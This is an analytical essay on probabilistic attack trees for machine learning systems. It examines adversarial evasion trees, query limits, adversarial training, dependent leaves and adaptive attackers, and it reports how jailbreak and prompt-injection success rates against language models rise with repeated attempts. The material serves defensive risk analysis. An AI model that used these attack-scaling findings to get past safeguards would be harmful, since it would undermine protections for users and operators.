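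Nicoletti and colleagues introduce their trees as a way to compute the probability that a campaign succeeds, but they note in a footnote that MITRE's data do not contain success rates. A technique that always works but that few attackers know would get a value near 0. The values for one goal also add up to 1, so if attackers start using an additional technique, all the others look less likely even though none has become harder. The numbers are still useful for deciding which techniques to defend against first. Nicoletti and colleagues treat them as a rough ranking, because public records cover only detected and reported attacks.

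### Yamaguchi and Aoki's evasion trees

Yamaguchi and Toshiaki Aoki's December 2023 study of evasion is the most detailed published attempt to put measured success rates for machine learning attacks into an attack tree. They note that an analyst estimates the chance of a break-in from past data, whereas the rate at which an altered image fools a classifier comes from an experiment. They therefore use separate nodes for attack methods, which hold measured error rates, and for conventional steps, such as getting access to the model or putting stickers on a sign.

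They also wanted a procedure that works for analysts who know security but not machine learning. Evasion methods have no public catalog like CVE, so the analyst builds the tree from the research literature in three stages:

1. List the attack methods in a table, with four attributes for each: whether it alters digital files or physical objects, whether it computes a separate alteration for each input or one for all inputs, whether it works in one step or many, and what the attacker must know about the model.
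2. Describe attack scenarios that between them can use every method in the table. A scenario is a list of conventional steps with its own values for the four attributes, and it can use only methods with the same values.
3. Turn each scenario into a branch, with one node for each attribute, then the scenario, then a list of its methods and a list of its conventional steps. Branches that begin with the same attributes share their upper nodes.

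For example, an attacker who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put stickers on it. This attack is physical, and the attacker computes the alteration for one particular sign, in many steps, with full knowledge of the model. The conventional steps are getting information about the model and attaching the stickers. RP2, a method designed for stickers, matches all four attributes. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does not, because it alters digital images in a single step. Matching attributes keeps an analyst from giving a sticker attack the success rate of a digital one.

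#### The formulas

Each node has two values, an attack probability and a minimum number of queries, and the analyst calculates them separately:

| Node | Attack probability | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|
| Method | error rate × frequency | queries the method uses |
| List of methods | maximum | minimum |
| Conventional step | a probability chosen by the analyst | queries the step uses |
| List of conventional steps | product | sum |
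| Scenario | value of the methods × value of the steps | queries for the methods + queries for the steps |
| Attribute node or root | sum of *wᵢ* × (value of child *i*) | minimum |

The error rate is the share of test images that the classifier misjudges after the attack. The "frequency" is a number between 0 and 1 based on how easy the method is to program, assuming that attackers use easy methods more often. The weights *wᵢ* represent how often attackers take each branch. White-box branches do not count toward the minimum number of queries, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model needs no queries.

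Yamaguchi and Aoki illustrate the calculation with a small tree:

- Fool the classifier (weighted sum)
  - White-box scenario, weight 0.1: 0.0072
  - Surrogate scenario, weight 0.3
    - Method (maximum)
      - A method that fools 40 percent of images: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
      - A method that fools 60 percent of images: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54
    - Conventional steps (product)
      - Get access to the model: 0.05
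      - Get information about the model with 500 queries: 0.08
      - Collect a public dataset: 0.1
  - Query scenario, weight 0.6
    - Method (maximum)
      - Boundary Attack, with 1,300 queries: 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36
      - SimBA, with 700 queries: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
    - Conventional step
      - Get access to the model: 0.05

Boundary Attack and SimBA both change an image repeatedly and use the model's answers as a guide. The query scenario has a value of 0.45 × 0.05 = 0.0225. The surrogate scenario has three conventional steps, which multiply to 0.0004, so its value is only 0.54 × 0.0004 = 0.000216. At the root the weighted sum is

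0.1 × 0.0072 + 0.3 × 0.000216 + 0.6 × 0.0225 = 0.0143

The published diagram shows 0.00109 at the root, which appears to be a slip, since the query scenario alone contributes 0.0135.

The surrogate scenario needs 500 queries and the query scenario needs 700, so the minimum at the root is 500. But almost all of the probability at the root comes from the query scenario, while the surrogate scenario works about once in 4,600 tries. An analyst who wants to know what 500 queries can achieve would have to keep each scenario's query count and probability together in a Pareto front.

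### The experiment

Yamaguchi and Aoki tested the method on three image classifiers, which recognized road signs, pneumonia in chest X-rays, and items of clothing. They ran 13 attack methods, 11 from a public library and two they wrote themselves, on 50 test images. They limited how much each attack could change an image.

They had to choose the other numbers. They gave methods from the library a frequency of 0.9 and the rest 0.7, and gave conventional steps probabilities between 0.01 and 0.1. The weights were 0.1 for white-box attacks, 0.3 for surrogates and 0.6 for query attacks. Where a branch had only white-box and surrogate attacks, the weights were 0.1 and 0.9. The weights for the other attributes varied by system.

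| Classifier | Scenarios | Nodes in the tree | Attack probability at the root | Minimum queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road signs | 7 | 68 | 0.0000539 | 215 |
| Chest X-rays | 8 | 77 | 0.00000858 | 10 |
| Clothing | 5 | 58 | 0.00105 | 50 |

For the clothing classifier, they also calculated the effect of four defenses. One was adversarial training, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data so that the model learns to resist evasion. The other three were making surrogates less accurate, making access to the model harder to get, and blocking any account that sends more than 50 queries. The figure of 50 came from the tree, where every attack without full knowledge of the model needed at least that many queries.

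| Defense | Attack probability | How the researchers represented the defense |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00105 | |
| Adversarial training | 0.00158 | They ran the attacks again on the retrained model |
| Less accurate surrogates | 0.00104 | They ran the attacks again with surrogates trained on half the data |
| Harder access | 0.000538 | They halved the probability of getting access |
| Query limit | 0.0000279 | They set methods that need more than 50 queries to zero |
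| Adversarial training and harder access | 0.000795 | |
| Adversarial training and query limit | 0.0000131 | |

The query limit alone reduced the root value to about 1/37 of what it was without defenses. The query limit and adversarial training together reduced it to about 1/80 of the undefended value, the largest reduction from any pair of defenses.

#### Why adversarial training raised the figure

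Adversarial training defends against evasion, but used alone it raised the attack probability by half. Yamaguchi and Aoki explain that it stopped white-box attacks and reduced the error rates of most surrogate attacks to zero, but made the classifier more vulnerable to one of the query methods. Query attacks were already the easiest route, so they determined the overall probability.

The table lets us check this explanation. All the query methods needed more than 50 queries, so the limit removed them completely and left 0.0000279 from all other attacks. Query attacks therefore made up about 97 percent of the original 0.00105. With adversarial training, the total was 0.00158, of which 0.0000131 came from other attacks. Adversarial training thus raised the contribution of query attacks from 0.00102 to 0.00157, while cutting that of all other attacks by about half.

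This also explains why adversarial training looks harmful alone but useful alongside a query limit. The limit removes the query attacks, leaving only the part that adversarial training improves. The tree shows this more clearly than a list of separate attacks and their success rates would. The increase itself is less certain, because results on 50 images can vary a good deal by chance.

Among the other defenses, the researchers measured the effects of adversarial training and weaker surrogates, but they entered the effects of harder access and the query limit by hand. The total consists almost entirely of query attacks, so halving the probability of access was bound to remove about half of it. The result doesn't show whether a real sign-up check would keep out half of all attackers.

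The estimated effect of the query limit rests on a stronger assumption, that the limit reduces SimBA's value to zero. With 100 queries, SimBA had a value of 0.56 on the clothing classifier, which means it fooled about 31 of the 50 images if its frequency was 0.9, as in the small example. An attacker who stopped at 50 queries would probably still fool some images, though fewer, and one with two accounts would have 100 queries again. The query limit therefore has the least evidence to support its effect, even though it produces the largest improvement in the table.

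### An average attacker and a careful one

The weighted sum describes an average attacker. In the small example, six out of ten attackers try the query scenario, three try a surrogate and one tries a white-box attack, regardless of which works best. Within each scenario, however, they always pick the method with the highest value. Kordy and colleagues advise analysts to specify whether a question is about a minimum, a maximum or an average. This calculation uses a maximum at one level of the tree and an average at the levels above it.

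An attacker who picks the best route would choose the query scenario, at 0.0225 instead of 0.0143. The difference is small at first but grows when a defense blocks that scenario completely, because the weights do not change. In the weighted sum, six out of ten attackers keep trying a route that no longer works. The table compares this with two other assumptions, that those attackers spread out over the remaining scenarios in proportion to their weights, and that every attacker takes the best route still open:

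| Assumption about attackers | Before the defense | After the defense | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| They keep to the original weights | 0.0143 | 0.00078 | 18 times |
| They spread out over the remaining scenarios | 0.0143 | 0.0020 | 7 times |
| They take the best remaining route | 0.0225 | 0.0072 | 3 times |

The defense looks six times as effective when the weights are fixed as when the attacker adapts. The published reduction to 1/37 has the same weakness, because it also comes from closing the most heavily used routes without letting attackers switch to others.

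An average can also fall even if the attacker has lost nothing. If an analyst adds a fourth scenario that never works, gives it a fifth of the weight and reduces the other weights in proportion, the root value drops from 0.0143 to 0.0114. Under a best-choice rule, the extra scenario would not change the root value.

The average is still the right figure for estimating how many attackers will succeed. If a shop faces 10,000 unsophisticated attackers a year and the weights reflect what they actually do, it can expect about 143 to succeed. The best route's probability of success does not give that number. But a shop that is worried about one skilled attacker, or is deciding which defense to buy, needs to know what attackers will do when their usual route is blocked.

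The weighted sum also avoids an error that affects total success probability, which is treating one shared leaf as several independent chances. Access to the model is a shared leaf because several scenarios require it. The weighted sum assumes that an attacker tries only one scenario, so the calculation multiplies in the access probability once per scenario before taking the average. The bottom-up procedure therefore gives the correct average even though the leaf appears in several branches.

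### Ease of coding as a probability

The "frequency" of a method is harder to defend. It rates how easy it is to get working code, and Yamaguchi and Aoki set it according to whether the method was in the software library. It can't be the share of attackers who use the method, because both query methods in the small example have a frequency of 0.9, and the shares would add up to 180 percent.

Multiplying by such a rating can make the wrong method look best. Suppose a library method rated 0.9 fools 40 of the 50 test images, and an experimental method rated 0.7 fools all 50. Their values are 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and 1.0 × 0.7 = 0.70, so taking the maximum selects the library method. An attacker who has both programs running would use the experimental one. The rating would make sense as the chance that the attacker gets the code running, but then it should depend on the attacker's skill and be close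 to 1 for anyone who has already done so.

It would be better to record the difficulty as a separate attribute. Minimum skill and minimum cost both have sound combination rules, and an analyst could then work out which attacks are open to a beginner and which to an expert. Without the rating, the query scenario in the small example has a value of 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025.

### How much of the root value is measured

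The query scenario contributes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.0135 to the root of the small example. Researchers measure only the first of these factors, the share of images on which SimBA succeeds. Even if SimBA succeeded on every image, the contribution would only double. Varying the guessed probability of access from 0.01 to 0.1, the range used in the experiment, changes the contribution tenfold, from 0.0027 to 0.027.

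The full trees depend on such guesses even more. They have between 18 and 28 conventional nodes, more than three per scenario, and each node has a value of at most 0.1. A scenario with three steps at 0.1 has a probability of 0.001 even if the attack then fools the classifier every time. The clothing classifier's root value is about 120 times that of the chest X-ray classifier, but the trees contain different scenarios and different weights, and either could account for much of the gap, so the ratio does not show that X-rays are harder to alter.

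Yamaguchi and Aoki suggest that analysts could take the probabilities for conventional steps from past data such as annual crime reports. Those reports mostly show how often crimes happen, but the probability on a leaf under an AND should be the chance that the step works when someone tries it. That chance is high for many conventional steps. For example, almost anyone can open an account if the classifier is a public service. Changing only the probability of the access step, which nobody measured, from 0.05 to 1 raises the value of the query scenario, without the coding factor, from 0.025 to 0.5.

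Ratios between root values are more reliable than the values themselves. Within a single scenario, the assumed numbers are the same before and after adversarial training, so they cancel in the ratio. The increase of about 50% in the contribution of query attacks is therefore mostly a measured result. But a ratio between totals depends on the weights. With a lower weight for query attacks and a higher one for white-box attacks, adversarial training could have reduced the total instead of raising it.

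### What later work kept

Separating attack methods from conventional steps is the most useful part of the design. When the owner retrains the classifier, the analyst repeats the experiments but keeps the estimates for break-ins. Tightening access does not change the measured error rates. The separation also makes it easy to see which numbers are guesses, as the calculations above show.

*FRAME* (2025), a risk assessment method for attacks on machine learning, also relies on measured success rates but does not require the analyst to run every attack. It searches a dataset of published results for records whose attack and target both resemble the case at hand. Each record has one success rate for digital attacks and another for physical ones. These rates are still shares of inputs or trials in someone else's experiment, so the analyst has to combine them with the chance of getting access and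 the attacker's budget before using them as probabilities on a tree.

Nagaraja and Bahsi draw a similar line in their trees for the hospital assistant. Each attack path is an ordered AND of preconditions, such as hijacking a user's session, and an execution step, such as injecting a malicious prompt. Since an OR takes its highest value, they do not need weights. But they replaced measured rates with exploitability scores, which come from a fixed formula:

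score = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

Each factor is a standard number for a category, such as "low" or "high" complexity. A typical network attack that needs an ordinary user's account and no help from a victim scores 2.8 if its complexity is low and 1.6 if it is high. The formula doesn't include the share of injected prompts that succeed, so a model that resists 99 percent of them could get the same score as one that resists none.

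One of Nagaraja and Bahsi's rules also reintroduces a kind of average attacker. The execution step takes on the complexity of the majority of its preconditions, and a tie counts as high complexity. Suppose an attacker has one easy way to hijack a session, the execution step is also easy, and the path scores 2.8. If the analyst discovers a second, more difficult way to hijack a session, the preconditions tie, and the scores of the execution step and the path both drop to 1.6. The lower score makes the system look safer, although the attacker can still use the easy way in. They call the tie rule conservative, but it lowers the estimated danger.

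In their other paper on the hospital assistant, Nagaraja and Bahsi score the likelihood of the most plausible path to each kind of harm from 1 to 5, based on how much technical skill and knowledge of hospital procedures it takes. The highest score applies if the exploit "is trivial or seen in field". A score of 5 can therefore stand for either ease or frequency of use. These can differ, because attackers may never use a trivial attack but often use one that takes months of work.

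## Repeated attempts and attacks that succeed or fail together

The seller's 95 percent chance of getting the knife picture past the filter in 60 uploads was calculated by assuming that each upload has an independent 5 percent chance. This is reasonable if only the filter's random cropping decides the result. If the picture itself decides it, a picture that fails once will fail every time, and the chance of success over all 60 uploads could be as low as 5 percent.

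### The usual formula

The calculation rests on three premises:

1. Each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*.
2. The attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of the next.
3. One success is enough.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the attacker succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, this is about 0.63.

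We can test the second premise with two hypothetical groups of shops. In one group, every filter accepts a random 1 percent of the attacker's uploads. In the other, 1 percent of the filters accept everything the attacker uploads and the rest accept nothing. A researcher who attacks each filter once will measure a success rate of 1 percent in both groups. After 100 attempts on each filter, the attacker has beaten 63 percent of the filters in the first group but only 1 percent in the second.

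The researcher can tell the groups apart only by attacking the same filters repeatedly. If each group has 100 filters and the researcher attacks each filter 100 times, about 100 of the 10,000 attempts succeed in either group. Those successes are spread over about 63 filters in one group and all occur on a single filter in the other.

The formula does hold in both groups for an attacker who doesn't care which shop displays the picture. If the attacker tries 100 randomly chosen shops once each, at least one attempt succeeds with probability 0.63, because the attempts are independent. A tree can therefore use the formula if its root is "get the picture past some shop's filter", but not if its root is "get it past this shop's filter".

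The formula can also underestimate the chance of success. A thief who tries all 100 settings of a combination lock, without repeating any, is certain to open it, although each setting has a 1 percent chance of being right. Query attacks on a classifier are more like this, since the attacker uses each answer to choose the next alteration. The analyst should treat the whole run of queries as one attempt, because the individual queries are not repeated attempts in the formula's sense.

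### Targets that differ in difficulty

Real targets usually lie between the two groups of shops, with some easy, some hard and many in the middle. Suppose that attempts on any one target are independent and that target *i* falls to each attempt with probability *pᵢ*. The share of targets that fall within *k* attempts is then

1 − average over all targets of (1 − *pᵢ*)^*k*

This mixture formula gives a result that is at least the average one-attempt rate and at most what the usual formula gives for that rate. Variation in difficulty lowers the result because attacks on easy targets succeed early, leaving later attempts for targets that are harder than average.

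The spread of success probabilities across targets also changes how fast the share of unbroken targets shrinks with repeated attempts. The table compares targets that all break with probability 0.5 per attempt with targets whose probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the even spread, the share still unbroken after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1).

| Attempts | Still standing if every target is at 0.5 | Still standing if difficulty is spread evenly |
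|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.09 |
| 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | 0.01 |

The share of targets that survive every attempt falls exponentially in the middle column. In the right-hand column it follows a power law, so with ten times as many attempts, about a tenth as many targets survive.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, used this difference to explain why the average success rate over repeated attempts followed a power law in the number of attempts, although simple probability predicts exponential progress on each single problem or request. Researchers had found this pattern both when language models attempted mathematics problems many times and when people made many attempts to "jailbreak" models, meaning to get them to comply with requests they are trained to refuse.

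Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the very hard targets determine how the average success rate changes with the number of attempts, *k*. If the density of targets near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b* − 1), the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls in proportion to *k*^(−*b*). Once failures are rare, that logarithm almost equals the share of failures. The even spread has *b* = 1. With *b* = 0.5, there are more very hard targets, and ten times as many attempts cut failures by a factor of only about three. Under mild conditions, such a power law also implies this kind of density near *p* = 0.

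They checked the explanation on records of jailbreak attempts for 159 harmful requests. On each request, failures fell exponentially, as the usual formula predicts. The averages across requests followed power laws for Claude, GPT-4 and Gemini models, but the attack success rate against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Llama 3 8B had complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts, so there were no very hard requests to slow the average.

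Such a tail is hard to measure. If a researcher makes 1,000 attempts on each target, a target that is broken once in 100,000 attempts will probably look unbreakable. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore fit a distribution to all the one-attempt success rates, and require it to put the right share of targets below the smallest rate the experiment can detect. On artificial data with a known exponent, this estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of the standard method, which fits a line to the averages. The method still assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the distribution. If some targets can never be broken, the success rate levels off below 100 percent instead of approaching it by a power law.

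### Measured rates over many attempts

Some developers publish attack success rates for repeated attempts in a system card, a document that describes a model's safety tests. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that these attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, on a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan.

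The next table compares these rates with the usual formula and with two simple mixtures, whose values are chosen here to fit the data.

| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63% | |
| Usual formula, every target at 4.7% | 4.7% | 38.2% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 63% of targets at 7.5%, the rest never fall | 4.7% | 34.1% | 63.0% | 63.0% |
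| 59% of targets at 7.9%, the rest at 0.1% | 4.7% | 33.5% | 62.9% | 84.9% |

At ten attempts the usual formula's estimate is only slightly too high, but at 100 the formula predicts almost certain success, even though more than a third of the attacks failed. Both mixtures fit all three measurements to within a percentage point. They differ by 22 percentage points at 1,000 attempts because the remaining targets are unbreakable in one and only very hard to break in the other. An analyst can put the measured rates on a leaf as a curve over the number of attempts, but shouldn't extend the curve far beyond the largest number tested.

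Attack success varied widely by setting in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. According to VentureBeat, attacks on the model while it operated a computer through its graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent within 200 attempts. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. The results for the two settings belong on separate leaves because their average would not accurately describe either setting.

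Newer models are much more resistant. The Decoder reports that in a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 percent for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for such attacks.

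An attack success rate measured at one number of attempts leaves the rate at other numbers uncertain. For example, suppose we know only that the rate for Opus 5 is 2.0 percent at 15 attempts. If attacks always succeed against the same 2 percent of targets and never against the rest, the rate at 100 attempts is also 2.0 percent. If all targets are equally hard, it is 1 − 0.98^(100/15), or 12.6 percent. Any other spread of difficulty gives a rate between these two, as long as attempts on the same target are independent. Few developers publish enough data to narrow this range. VentureBeat compared the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that only Anthropic's showed how the rate rises with repeated attempts.

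### Leaves that rise and fall together

The same problem arises between different leaves. Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 pictures with the help of a surrogate model and tries each of them on the filters of two shops. Each filter accepts 500. The number of pictures that pass at least one filter depends on how far the two sets overlap:

| Overlap | Pass both filters | Pass at least one |
|---|---|---|
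| The filters never accept the same picture | 0 | 1,000 |
| The filters are independent | 250 | 750 |
| The filters accept exactly the same pictures | 500 | 500 |

For two leaves at 0.5, the OR can therefore lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the AND anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Independence gives 0.75 and 0.25. For leaves with any probabilities *x* and *y*, the limits are

- OR: at least the larger of *x* and *y*, at most *x* + *y* or 1, whichever is smaller
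- AND: at least *x* + *y* − 1 or 0, whichever is larger, at most the smaller of *x* and *y*

The OR and the AND always add up to *x* + *y*, so whatever dependence takes from one it gives to the other.

Models trained for the same task tend to make similar distinctions, so a picture that fools one shop's filter is more likely than average to fool another's. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger if the attacker needs to fool only one shop, and understates it if a single shop uses both filters and the picture must pass each. Two filters that each miss 10 percent of altered pictures would both miss 1 percent if they were independent, but they could both miss as many as 10 percent.

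How well attacks transfer depends on the models. Adversarial training, for example, weakened most of Yamaguchi and Aoki's surrogate attacks but strengthened one query attack. An analyst who doesn't know whether a target has had such training is therefore uncertain about both leaves, but one tends to be strong when the other is weak. The OR node's probability of success can then be higher than it would be if the two attacks were independent.

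Separate transfer rates for each target don't show whether attacks on those targets succeed or fail together. If a surrogate's pictures fool filter A half the time and filter B half the time, all three rows of the table remain possible. The experimenter has to record which pictures fooled which filter and report the share that fooled both.

### Giving the common cause its own leaf

The simplest remedy is to add the common cause to the tree. Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 pictures pass both filters. The analyst can explain this with a shared leaf, "the alteration exploits something both filters learned", with probability 0.625, and a separate leaf for each filter with probability 0.8:

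- Get the picture past a filter (AND)
  - The alteration exploits something both filters learned: 0.625
  - It works on at least one of them (OR)
    - It works on filter A: 0.8
    - It works on filter B: 0.8

Each filter alone still accepts a picture with probability 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5. Both accept it with probability 0.625 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4, which matches the measured value, and at least one accepts it with probability 0.625 × 0.96 = 0.6. When a larger tree cannot be regrouped so that the shared leaf appears only once, the decision diagrams of Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues give the correct probability.

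The 0.625 is inferred from the rates for one filter and for both, and other explanations could produce the same rates. A third filter of the same kind would test this explanation. If its leaf also has probability 0.8, all three filters should accept a picture with probability 0.625 × 0.8³ = 0.32.

Repeated attempts can have the same structure. The first mixture for Opus 4.5 is equivalent to an AND of "this target can be broken", which has a probability of 0.63, and "at least one attempt works", where each attempt has a probability of 0.075. This tree is easy to draw because the shared leaf has only two values. The mixture with hard but breakable targets needs a separate set of attempt probabilities for each kind of target, which an ordinary leaf cannot hold.

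### Attaching a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network can represent more complicated dependence. It is a diagram in which each node is a variable and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node has a table that gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. The probability that all the variables take a particular set of values is the product of the matching entries, one from each table.

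*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021) points out that an attack tree is a special case of such a network. For instance, the table for an AND node gives a probability of 1 when all the node's children succeed and 0 otherwise. An analyst could therefore convert the whole tree into a network and add arrows wherever steps influence each other.

Kordy, Pouly and Schweitzer, in *A Probabilistic Framework for Security Scenarios with Dependent Actions*, keep the tree and attach a separate network that covers only the leaves. The tree determines which combinations of leaves reach the root, and the network gives the probability of each combination.

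In their example, an attacker wants to infect a computer. The attacker must deliver a virus by e-mail or on a USB stick and get it to run. Anti-virus software stops the attack if it is running, unless the attacker has replaced it with a fake. The user installs the software with probability 0.6, and once installed, it runs with probability 0.9. The network also makes the virus's chance of running depend on how it arrived, with a probability of 0.2 after an e-mail alone, 0.8 after a USB stick alone and 0.9 after both.

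Adding up the successful combinations gives a total success probability of 0.292. If the analyst gives each leaf its correct average probability but treats all the leaves as independent, the result is 0.303. The difference is small only because two larger errors nearly cancel:

| Part of the tree | With the network | Leaves treated as independent |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker delivers the virus and it runs | 0.472 | 0.392 |
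| Working anti-virus software stops it | 0.378 | 0.227 |
| The attack succeeds | 0.292 | 0.303 |

The calculation that assumes independence understates the protection from anti-virus software, because it assigns some probability to the software running on computers where it isn't installed. This would mislead a defender comparing the software with a ban on USB sticks, even though the figure at the root of the tree is almost right.

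Kordy and colleagues also define the probability of the most probable attack, which is 0.063 here. This differs slightly from the probability of the most likely attack used for the shop tree, because it is the chance of one complete combination of steps, including those that do not happen. The absence of a fake anti-virus program therefore contributes a factor of 0.7. Their tables also combine the chance that an attacker takes a step with the chance that the step works, and these need to be separated. They filled in the tables by intuition and left estimating such values to other research.

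For the shop's filter, a network could have one node for the difficulty of the banned picture, with arrows to the query attack and to transfer from the surrogate. Suppose that half of all pictures are easy and half are hard:

| | Easy picture | Hard picture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query attack works | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Transfer works | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The averages match the values already on the shop tree. But if the query attack fails, the picture is probably a hard one, so the surrogate is less useful as a backup. Calculating the total success probability separately for easy and hard pictures and averaging the results gives 0.561 instead of 0.583. The attack most likely to succeed is still poisoning, at 0.378, because it doesn't depend on the picture and the other routes are still less likely to work.

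The extra computation can be small. A direct sum over the anti-virus example covers 2¹¹ combinations, counting the tree's inner nodes. Kordy and colleagues instead remove one variable at a time and combine only the tables in which it appears, so no step handles more than 2⁵ combinations. This cut their program's running time from 3.422 seconds to 0.031 seconds. For other trees, the saving depends on how closely connected the leaves are.

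Getting the data is harder. A leaf that depends on *n* yes-or-no conditions needs 2^*n* probabilities instead of one, and researchers seldom report success rates separately for easy and hard pictures.

### Reporting bounds

An analyst who cannot estimate the dependence can report a range. On a proper tree, the analyst can apply the limits for OR and AND from the bottom up to calculate the lowest and highest values at each node. If any of the shop tree's leaves may depend on any other, the root's value lies between 0.20 and 1, a range too wide to be of much use.

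The range shrinks if the analyst allows dependence only where there is reason to expect it. The outcomes of the query attack and the surrogate attack both depend on the picture, but opening an account and the shop's retraining schedule do not.

| Assumption | Total success probability |
|---|---|
| Any leaves may depend on each other | 0.20 to 1 |
| Only the query and surrogate attacks may depend on each other | 0.534 to 0.633 |
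| The same, but success in one never makes the other less likely | 0.534 to 0.583 |
| Half the pictures easy, half hard | 0.561 |
| All leaves independent | 0.583 |

In the third row, the independent value is the upper end of the range. The usual calculation is therefore a cautious estimate for the defender when the children of an OR tend to succeed together. For an AND whose children tend to succeed together, the usual calculation gives the lower end of the range, so a cautious defender should use the upper limit, which is the smaller of the two probabilities.

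### Attackers who choose as they go

In all these calculations, the attacker decides on every step in advance. A real attacker sees whether one step has worked before attempting the next. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson revised their earlier model to allow for this. The attacker chooses an order for the steps, skips any step that can no longer affect the result, and stops as soon as the goal is reached or becomes impossible.

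They prove that with independent leaves this does not change the probability of success, because the attacker skips only steps that make no difference. The expected expenses fall, however. Suppose the shop's attacker tries poisoning first, then the query attack, then the surrogate:

| Step | Cost | Chance that the attacker gets to it | Expected expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert doctored pictures | $60 | 1 | $60.00 |
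| The shop retrains the filter | $0 | 0.6 | $0.00 |
| Try the backdoor | $40 | 0.54 | $21.60 |
| Open an account | $10 | 0.622 | $6.22 |
| Query attack | $200 | 0.311 | $62.20 |
| Train a surrogate | $300 | 0.156 | $46.65 |
| Transfer | $20 | 0.124 | $2.49 |
| Total | $630 | | $199.16 |

The attacker still succeeds with probability 0.583 but spends $199 on average instead of $630. If the banned image is worth $1,000, poisoning alone is the best plan for an attacker who must pay for everything in advance. An attacker who can wait for results does better by keeping the other two routes in reserve, which raises the expected profit from $296 to $384. Waiting may be a serious obstacle in practice, since the shop might not retrain its filter for months.

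The order in which the attacker tries the leaves matters too. Jürgenson and Willemson's algorithm evaluates one fixed order on a proper tree in time at most proportional to the square of the number of leaves. But the number of possible orders grows quickly, from 5,040 for seven leaves to more than a trillion for 15.

#### When failure is informative

Waiting for results can also raise the probability of success. With a limited budget, this happens even if the leaves are independent, because the attacker can save queries on one step and use them on another. When leaves depend on each other, the attacker can also learn about the remaining steps from a failure.

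Suppose the shop uses one of two filters with equal probability, and the attacker doesn't know which. Alteration A always fools one filter and never the other, and alteration B does the reverse. The attacker needs to get two pictures accepted and can make only three uploads. A plan fixed in advance can work against only one of the filters, because working against both would take four uploads, so it succeeds half the time. An attacker who reacts to each result can always succeed by first uploading one picture with alteration A to learn which filter the shop uses. If the filter accepts it, the attacker uses A on the other picture. If not, the attacker uses the two remaining uploads to submit both pictures with B.

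A failed attempt can also be a reason to give up on a target. In the mixture where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.075 against 63 percent of targets and never succeeds against the rest, the next attempt has a 4.7 percent chance of success at the start, 3.3 percent after ten failures and about 0.25 percent after 50. The usual formula would keep the chance at 4.7 percent after any number of failures. An attacker who would accept any target should move on, while one who needs this particular target has to decide whether another attempt is worthwhile.

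#### The best plan, or a ceiling on it

A fully adaptive attacker can choose any remaining step after each result. The best plan can be calculated backward. Once the goal is reached, the attacker has its full value, and once it is out of reach, nothing. In every other situation, the value is the highest of zero, for stopping, and the following amount for each step still available:

−(cost of the step) + *p* × (value after success) + (1 − *p*) × (value after failure)

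If the leaves depend on each other, *p* must be the probability given everything the attacker has seen so far. Each leaf can be untried, successful or failed, so a tree with *n* leaves has up to 3^*n* situations. This is 2,187 for the shop tree and about 7.6 trillion for a tree with 27 leaves. Jürgenson and Willemson considered full adaptivity too complicated for the methods of the time, so their attacker keeps to a fixed order.

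If a defender only needs to know whether any plan is profitable, the analyst can calculate an upper limit on the attacker's profit. The calculation assumes an attacker stronger than any real one, who can repeat each failed step, with the same chance of success every time, until it works. A step with cost *c* and probability *p* then costs *c*/*p* on average. The order of the steps no longer matters, and the analyst only has to find the cheapest set of steps that completes the attack. For the shop, poisoning costs $60/0.6 + $40/0.7, or about $157, and the query route costs $420. If a banned image is worth less than $157 to the attacker, no plan on this tree is profitable, even if the attacker adapts to the results of earlier steps.

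This ceiling still holds when some targets can never be broken, because the imaginary attacker eventually breaks them and so does better than a real one. It can fail when the attacker learns from earlier attempts. The thief at the combination lock rules out each combination he tries, so he needs 50.5 attempts on average, whereas the ceiling is based on an average of 100.

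## What a defense node does to an attack that succeeds some of the time

The trees so far include only the attacker's actions. An attack-defense tree adds the defender's countermeasures and the attacker's responses to them, so an analyst can calculate how much a defense helps. In the original notation, a working defense stops the attack it is attached to, but defenses for machine learning models usually make an attack succeed less often or require more resources.

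### Two players in one tree

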